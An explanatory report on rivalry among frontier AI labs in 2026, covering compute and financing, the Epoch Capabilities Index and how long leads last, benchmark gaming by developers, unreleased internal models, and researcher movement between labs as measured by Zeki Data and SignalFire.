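# Competition among frontier AI labs: researchers, narrow leads and paying for the next training run

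## What a frontier lab needs and how labs compete

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the frontier, which is the capability of the best model at a given date. The public frontier counts only released models. Labs also train models they never release, so the best existing model may be better than the best released one. People who write about AI risk also call these firms "AI labs" or "frontier AI companies", as in Alignment Forum's *Frontier AI Companies*.

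Some frontier labs are less like labs now than when they began. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a group of its former leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. Both now sell AI to businesses and the public, and both want to list on the stock market to raise more capital, according to Associated Press' *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). They compete with each other, and with a few much larger technology companies, for customers, computing power and a small group of experienced researchers.

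### The main labs in December 2026

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are independent companies, but their ties to suppliers limit that independence. Amazon and Google have put large sums into Anthropic. Those two and Microsoft also rent it computing power, resell Claude to their customers and build models that compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Two of OpenAI's suppliers, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to invest in it in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Smaller independent labs include Thinking Machines Lab, which sells models, and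 Safe Superintelligence, which Newcomer's *The AI 100* lists among the labs without a public product.

The other three labs on Epoch AI's list are part of larger firms. Google owns Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Instagram, runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the rocket company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. A rich parent company can fund a lab through a bad year. Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on and earns nearly all its revenue from AI. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites this weakness from the company's share prospectus. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models, so it is hard to say exactly which companies belong in this group.

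In China the best-known developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (the GLM models) and MiniMax. They publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Their best models trail the best American ones by some months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Whether the Chinese developers count as frontier labs depends on how far behind a lab can be and still qualify, and the answer has changed before. Envisioning's glossary entry *Frontier lab* gives the example of DeepSeek, which was on nobody's list of frontier labs in 2023 but had been added by 2025.

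### Compute, researchers, data and methods

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses to train and run models. A training run is the large computation that produces a new model. During the run, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts its training data better. Labs usually then train the model further on selected examples, followed by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on set tasks. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

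OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. The labs inside Google and Meta can use their parent companies' enormous stocks of chips, but they have to share them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described how Google rents many of its chips to outside customers, while Meta needs a large part of its own for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A parent company's total stock of chips is therefore a poor measure of what its lab can use.

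Before the training run that produces a released model, researchers test ideas at small and medium scale, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that never go on sale. Some of this work is what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", trial runs that prepare for the final one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent most of their research compute budget on something other than the final runs of released models. The sample is small, and the figures are for spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail or sit waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

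Through that search, a lab learns which data to include and in what proportions, how to arrange the training, and which promising ideas fail at large scale. A second company can use these methods without taking them from the first, which is not true of chips. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier could learn what works from the leaders, skip much of the experimenting and reach similar results for a fraction of the cost. Their data only partly support this. MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

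Experienced researchers seem to be scarce mainly because the experience is hard to get. Universities train many people who understand how neural networks learn, but far fewer people have helped plan a training run at the largest scale, watched it go wrong and worked out why, since only a handful of organisations can pay for such runs. Much of what researchers learn from these runs is tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down. A lab that wants this knowledge quickly has to hire someone who already has it, and that person usually works for a competitor.

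Labs' offers fit this account. Meta began making nine-figure offers in 2025, and in 2026 several of the field's most prominent researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Noam Shazeer, changed employers, as Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* reported. High pay is imperfect evidence of scarcity, because a company might also pay to keep a researcher from a rival. The cost of chips gives labs another reason to pay well. In the accounts that Epoch AI examined, MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than twice as much on compute as on staff. At labs with such budgets, a researcher who can tell which experiments are not worth running may save the company more than a very large salary costs.

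Chips also help labs attract researchers. Mark Zuckerberg promised candidates for Meta's new lab a great deal of compute as well as money. A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs thousands of chips to test it, so a lab short of chips may struggle to keep its staff, however well it pays.

AI is beginning to do some of the researchers' work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, was doubling roughly every month. It is too early to tell whether this will make experienced researchers less necessary or make them more valuable by letting each of them direct more experiments.

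### One supply of chips for three uses

Training runs, research experiments and inference can all run on much the same hardware, so they compete for a lab's chips. OpenAI used more of its compute for research and training than for inference in 2024, but by 2025 the split was about even. Revenue from growing use of a model pays for future research, but serving that use leaves fewer chips for current research. When chips are in short supply, a lab cannot solve this problem just by spending more. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* described an industry that was spending at a record rate and still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

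Labs respond by dropping some lines of work. Newcomer reported that Anthropic has abandoned video altogether to reserve its training runs for its core models, and that OpenAI closed Sora, its main video project.

The three uses are becoming less interchangeable at some companies. In April 2026, Google introduced one chip for large-scale training and another for inference, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026*. A lab with specialised chips cannot shift them as easily from one job to the other, and it still has to decide, when it orders them, how to divide its money and electricity between the two.

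### The loop from one model to the next

A lab needs researchers and compute to build a model. The model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the researchers and compute behind the next one. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes the company's business in nearly these terms, as a flywheel in which investment in compute leads to better models, better models to wider use, and wider use to revenue.

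Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) noted that the largest labs plan infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. They therefore depend on shareholders and lenders who expect later models to earn more. Observers disagree about how much the labs depend on this money. Michael Field, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told Associated Press that the labs were "burning through cash to win the AI race". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, counters that Anthropic has spent very little of what it raised and had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Both can be right, since the largest bills are not yet due. Labs reserve compute years ahead and must often pay for it whether or not they use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging the growth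 of demand by one year could bankrupt the company.

A rival can keep a lab from building its next model by hiring the people who would build it or by taking the chips it needs. Some of the chips Anthropic uses already belong to a competitor, SpaceXAI. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported that Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from SpaceXAI under agreements that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. Anthropic lists intense competition and a failure to secure enough computing power among its major risks, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

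A released model can bring in more than it costs to run and still never repay its development if a rival's product replaces it too soon. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* treats this as the central doubt about the business. Anthropic is exposed to this risk because more than four-fifths of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express. Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount, but the others can cut their bills by using Claude less. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

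A lab can hurt its competitors by charging less, even if its model is not better. Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at about half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in the second half of 2026. Lower prices do not always reduce revenue, because customers may use more, but they make it harder to predict when a model will earn back its cost.

Investors can also switch from one lab to another. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2026 that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic looked more disciplined. Labs inside Google or Meta are less exposed to this pressure because their parent companies can keep funding them.

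### How a race differs from ordinary competition

In ordinary competition, a firm can sell the same good product for years alongside its rivals, though it loses some customers if one of them improves. In a race, part of the reward goes to whoever is first or ahead, so a rival's progress lowers the value of a company's own. Suppose a lab finishes a model in December that would have been the best in the world in September. If another lab released an equally good model in October, the lab can't charge as much for its December model and will have a harder time persuading investors that it leads, even if the model does everything its makers hoped.

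Several AI labs earn large revenues at once, so the leader does not take the whole market. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026 while Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of the spending, so many customers will pay extra for a model they consider better. But a lead in quality does not last. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model quality, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the lead had changed hands "again". Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that with leads this small, a company is unlikely to keep its advantage unless it keeps improving its models or offers something else that customers value.

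The reward for being first would grow if AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, because an early lead might then widen by itself. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this is the core of Anthropic's plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that stronger safeguards can delay its models and weaken its position against competitors, so the closeness of the rivalry matters to the public as well as to investors.

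### Closeness, movement and spending

Accounts of the rivalry among frontier labs often conflate how close the labs are, why researchers move between them, and why the labs keep paying for larger training runs. Closeness can be measured, for example, by the lag, which is the number of months between one lab reaching a capability level and another reaching it.

Measuring how far one lab's models lag behind another's cannot establish why researchers move between labs. Suppose researchers moved most often between labs with similar models. They might move because they give up little by switching to a lab that is just as good. The moves might just as easily make the models similar, if researchers bring their old lab's methods with them. Or heavy investment could have caused both, by letting several companies buy enough chips to catch up and make large offers to each other's staff.

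Narrow leads cannot be the whole reason that spending has grown. A lab with a secure lead might still pay for a larger run if it expected customers to want the better model. A lab that is well behind can also spend heavily. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Meta as "spending big to try to catch up".

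## How far apart the leading labs are

A company that releases a new model usually publishes a chart of benchmark scores to show that the model is the best available. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. A single benchmark is a poor basis for comparing labs because the best models soon get nearly everything right, which leaves little difference between their scores, and because evaluators rarely run every model on every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces both problems by combining results from many benchmarks into one score for each model.

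### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They began with 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so most of the possible pairings of model and benchmark were missing. They borrowed an idea from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the AI version each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models become capable enough for the test. Together they give a predicted score:

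score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 160 should score about 88%, and one at 170 about 98%. The first ten points of capability above 150 add 38 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 10, so it is hard to tell which model is better from scores on a nearly solved test.

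A program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, using least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that never took the same test still end up on the same scale if enough other models took both tests.

The fit determines only relative positions. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by ten, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gap should represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. The current index uses more than 50 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

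One number cannot describe everything a model does, but on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores, although Ho and colleagues had fitted it to those same scores. Capability also closely tracked a separate measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

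### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, 98 days, belonged to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the July 2026 analysis, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

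The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets these figures as signs that GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared and that competition has become fiercer since. Labs also release models more often now. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro between February and April 2026, and each took first place from another OpenAI model.

Changes in the leading model are an imperfect measure of rivalry, because the new leader sometimes comes from the same company. In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, only nine of the 17 changes since GPT-4 moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held first place for all but 39 days, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro led. A typical model leads for weeks, but one company can stay in front for half a year.

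OpenAI's lead during that long run was often small. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models are 1.2 points apart. Anthropic had not led the index since 2024, but it was only about a month behind.

Some changes of leader are also too small to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, even one well within the margin of error. In June 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160, as ProPakistani reported. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in the July analysis, and Fable 5 led again in the September data, by 0.8. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so old scores move a little. Both models' scores have 90% intervals of about three points either way, so it seems fairest to call them level.

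Leads are short partly because methods spread between labs, and a short lead leaves a company less time to earn back the cost of a model.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners. Epoch AI calculated this lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of randomly resampled versions of the data. If it must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

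The lag between the United States and China has been longer, averaging seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The 14-month gap came just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two lags largely cover the same models, and much of the difference between four months and seven probably comes from the different periods and tests. The China comparison treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point.

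Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026. Under the same one-point rule, its score in the September data matches the American frontier just before GPT-5.4 Pro appeared on 5 March. The lag at K3's release was therefore a little over four months, which fits the German broadcaster DW's description of China as "lagging by just a few months". But a lag measured this way grows every day until the follower releases a better model. No Chinese model had beaten K3 by 1 September, so the lag had grown to about six months.

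### Turning points into months

Converting a gap in points into a gap in time requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, a 3-point gap equals 2.4 months (3 ÷ 15 × 12). Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models, a gap of 8 points, or four months, imply a faster rate of about 2 points a month, which would make the same 3-point gap 1.5 months.

The faster rate is probably too high, because the 8 points are a plain difference between scores, while the four months come from the lenient test. The stricter test gives 8 points in six months, or 16 points a year. Epoch AI's directly fitted trend is close to this, with the frontier rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, a 3-point gap is about two and a half months.

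Models without the reasoning method improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate a 3-point gap would have amounted to half a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace changed in April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. A lab that stays the same number of points behind the leader is therefore fewer months behind than it used to be.

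### The order of the labs in late 2026

The table lists each company's best model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column converts each model's gap to the leader into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
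| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were practically level, and every other lab was at least four months behind. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta were no closer to the front than the best Chinese developers, so only Anthropic and OpenAI held the so-called American lead at that point. The order from third place to eighth means little because the margins of error overlap.

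A company's rank also depends on where it is in its release cycle. Google's best entry came from Flash, its line of smaller models, because it had released no new Pro model since February. On 4 September a second index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra second. Meta was the third-ranked company and Google the seventh, behind SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google, which had looked between four and five months behind at the start of September, then released its Gemini 4 models. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon was the model Claude Fable 5.2 had to overtake for first place on a widely cited index, as PYMNTS reported.

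### Training for the test

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train their models to do well on them. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, soon after its release in April. The model looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

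The difference was greatest on tests whose questions are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI is an American agency and not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not afterwards pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

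The ECI holds up fairly well in this case. Its September data put the April version of V4 Pro at 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150, which agrees with CAISI. The index includes results from developers' own reports, which could favour a model that did well on tests its developer chose, but Epoch AI also runs tests itself and collects independent results. Epoch AI nevertheless warns that open-weight developers seem to train harder for public benchmarks than closed labs do, so its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. Artificial Analysis has responded to the same problem by doubling the weight of private test material in its index, to 40%.

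Safeguards can distort scores in the other direction. When its safety filters flag a request, Claude Fable 5 sometimes passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others counted the refusals and substitute answers as part of what a customer gets. With companies less than a point apart, this choice could decide which one ranks first.

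### Differences between tasks

Two companies with equal overall scores can be far apart on the work a particular customer needs. Coding is the most important case. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was only a point or two ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard software engineering test, it scored 80.3% against 58.6% for GPT-5.5, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Fable 5 also led in mathematics, scoring 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

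Gaps like these do not prove that a lab has specialised, because where a benchmark's curve is steep, a small difference in general capability produces a large difference in score. Models that score above or below what their overall capability predicts are better evidence. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that mix text with other media.

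Newer models show the same pattern, though the leader varies even within office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether AI agents can prepare taxes from a client's records. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. But in Artificial Analysis's September results, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on questions about long professional documents, and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. A business that mainly wants software or tax returns may see a clear leader even though the overall index shows a tie.

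### Models that nobody outside can test

Every ranking so far covers models that outsiders can use, so a lab's position depends partly on what it releases and when. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. While Astra was held back, the public record understated what OpenAI had built. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a broad release at the beginning of September, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

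Some models never reach the public. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was noticeably better than its best existing models at many of the company's own tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the company's most powerful line, earlier in the year. An unreleased model like this earns nothing directly from customers, but it can help the company build its next model.

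The gap seems to have widened by the end of November. Axios reported then that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* both relay this account, so they do not confirm it independently. The mathematical results are more concrete evidence. Both articles repeat Axios' report that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. One of OpenAI's internal models contributed to proofs of hundreds of other problems. According to Daily Sabah, staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did,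 public rankings would show less and less of the competition between them.

None of this shows which company is ahead in private, or by how much. Suppose two labs have equally good public models, but one has an internal model four months ahead of its public one and the other's is only one month ahead. The first lab then leads by three months in private, or about 3.5 points at the recent pace. A public lead can also overstate the private one, if the lab that trails in public is holding more back.

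Outsiders could settle how far apart the labs are only if the labs let them test internal models on common benchmarks, and even that might not be enough. Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

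## How many researchers change labs, and where they go

Outsiders can often see when a lab's researchers change jobs, even though they cannot test its unreleased models. Researchers announce their moves on social media and update their LinkedIn profiles, which data companies collect to count the moves. The most detailed recent count comes from Zeki Data, a British firm. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results that August.

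Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. They included research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a broad title that AI labs give to many kinds of engineer. Zeki left out managers, executives, interns, non-technical staff and anyone who mainly deals with customers.

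Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a lab hires for each person who leaves in the same period. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, though the latest figure covers only part of the quarter because Zeki compiled the data in August. DeepMind was still gaining staff, since any ratio above 1 means a lab is growing. For 2025, Zeki put Meta's ratio at 3, OpenAI's at 5.7 and Anthropic's at 22.

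### From the ratio to a departure rate

The 22 to 1 ratio depends as much on how fast Anthropic hires as on how content its people are. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers and each lose ten in a year, so researchers at both are equally likely to leave. The first lab hires 160 people and grows by 150%, which makes its ratio of hires to departures 16 to 1. The second hires 20 and grows by 10%, so its ratio is only 2 to 1.

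If the growth rate is known, it is easy to work back to the share of staff who left. Call the number of staff at the start of the year N, the number who leave D, and the ratio R. The lab hires R × D people, so it grows by (R − 1) × D. If its growth rate is g, that increase also equals g × N, which gives:

departure rate = D / N = g / (R − 1)

According to Zeki, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. The formula therefore gives yearly departures of about 7% of staff at Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and 21% at OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7). On these figures, OpenAI's researchers were about three times as likely to leave as Anthropic's.

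These estimates are rough because they combine average growth rates since 2022 with ratios for 2025 alone. If Anthropic only doubled its staff in 2025, its departure rate was closer to 5%, and if OpenAI grew by half, its rate was about 11%. The formula also divides by the staff at the start of the year, though both labs had far more people by the end. Dividing by the year's average headcount lowers the estimates to about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI. The order of the two labs is more certain than the percentages, because OpenAI would have had to grow by less than 34% in 2025 to match a 7% rate at Anthropic.

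DeepMind's falling ratio is harder to interpret, because a lab that hires less has a lower ratio even if no more people leave. If its research staff had kept growing by 27% a year, the drop from 12 to 2 would mean that the departure rate rose from about 2.5% a year to 27%. But DeepMind may well be growing more slowly now. If its research staff is growing by only 5% a year, a ratio of 2 means that 5% leave each year.

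Reorganisation inside Google could also distort the count. CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, citing Reuters, reports that Google told staff in August that some teams were moving from DeepMind into the main company. People on those teams who changed the employer on their profiles might be counted as departures, although they never left Google.

Zeki also found that, over 12 months, 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text), against 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but it is a loss of share and probably not of people. At two hires per departure, every 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and the 200 newcomers about 31. DeepMind would have lost specialists overall only if it hired fewer than about 1.2 people for each one who left.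 The figures do not cover seniority, so the newcomers may have been less experienced than the people they replaced.

### SignalFire's figures from 2025

Before Zeki's study, most articles on the subject relied on SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The report also advertises the database that the firm uses to help those companies recruit. It found that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures predate most of the moves in this section.

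Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80% means that about 89% stayed each year (the square root of 80%) and about 11% left.

| Lab | Hires per departure, 2025 (Zeki) | Headcount growth per year (Zeki) | Estimated yearly departures | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 7% | 80% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 21% | 67% | 18% |
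| Google DeepMind | – | 27% | – | 78% | 12% |
| Meta | 3 | – | – | 64% | 20% |

The two sources agree fairly well on OpenAI, and both show Anthropic losing fewer people than OpenAI, though they measure different things. SignalFire tracked employees in all roles, and its Meta figure covers the whole company because Meta's AI staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn. SignalFire (2026) also reported attrition of about 9% among engineers at a dozen large technology companies. If that is a yearly rate, Anthropic's departures look ordinary for the industry and OpenAI's look high.

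In its best-known figures, published in 2025, SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was new and fashionable and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. It did not explain whether it had adjusted for the sizes of the labs. If it only counted moves, the larger lab would tend to lose more people because it employs more.

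Movement between two labs can be mostly one-way and still involve few people. DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its new employees as Anthropic did, even though almost everyone who moved between the two went to Anthropic.

Journalists still quote these ratios as if they were current. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* quoted the DeepMind figure in June 2026. SignalFire's 2026 report, which came out the same month, has no new retention or movement figures for individual labs.

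### Destinations and sources

Zeki found that 25% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In total, 60% went to these three direct rivals.

The labs' own hiring draws on a wider range of companies. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer ranked the employers from which Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind recruit most often. Google came first for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta second. Anthropic's next four were the payments company Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and the data company Databricks. OpenAI was not among Anthropic's six main sources, and Anthropic was not among OpenAI's ten. People who leave DeepMind usually join a competitor, but many people who join Anthropic or OpenAI have never worked at a frontier lab. DeepMind's largest source was internal transfers, which is another reason to be careful with its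 ratio.

DeepMind's share of hiring has fallen most in its home region, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It made 49% of all research and advanced-engineering hires there in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. This was the sharpest fall Zeki recorded for a major lab in any region, and it named Anthropic and the French lab Mistral AI as the main gainers. The drop does not prove that DeepMind hired fewer people, because its share can also fall when other companies open offices and start hiring.

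### The main moves since mid-2025

Meta started the current round of hiring in June 2025, when it agreed to pay billions for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data. As part of the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI work. Mark Zuckerberg then approached researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, often in person, according to OODA Loop. One of the most senior recruits was Shengjia Zhao, who left OpenAI in June and became chief scientist of Meta's new group a month later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had hired a "few great people" but that none of OpenAI's best had accepted its offers.

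Jiahui Yu, whom Zuckerberg had personally recruited to Meta, left in August 2026 after 14 months, according to VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta*.

The next large group of moves began at Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had founded it with about 20 former OpenAI employees, according to Verdict. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in the autumn of 2025. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced the return of two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and of Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's departure. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that Murati told staff the company had dismissed him, while OpenAI said it had been arranging to hire him for several weeks. Lilian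 Weng, a fourth co-founder, left in the summer, and Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) cited a report that she had also returned to OpenAI.

Zoph and Metz soon moved again. Zoph left OpenAI in June, according to Cadena 3's *Barret Zoph, cofundador de Thinking Machines, se une a Google*, and joined Google DeepMind as a vice president of research in late August. He had earlier spent six years at Google. Metz went to Meta the same week (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). The two men have changed employer six times between them since 2024, so a list of moves can overstate how many people are involved.

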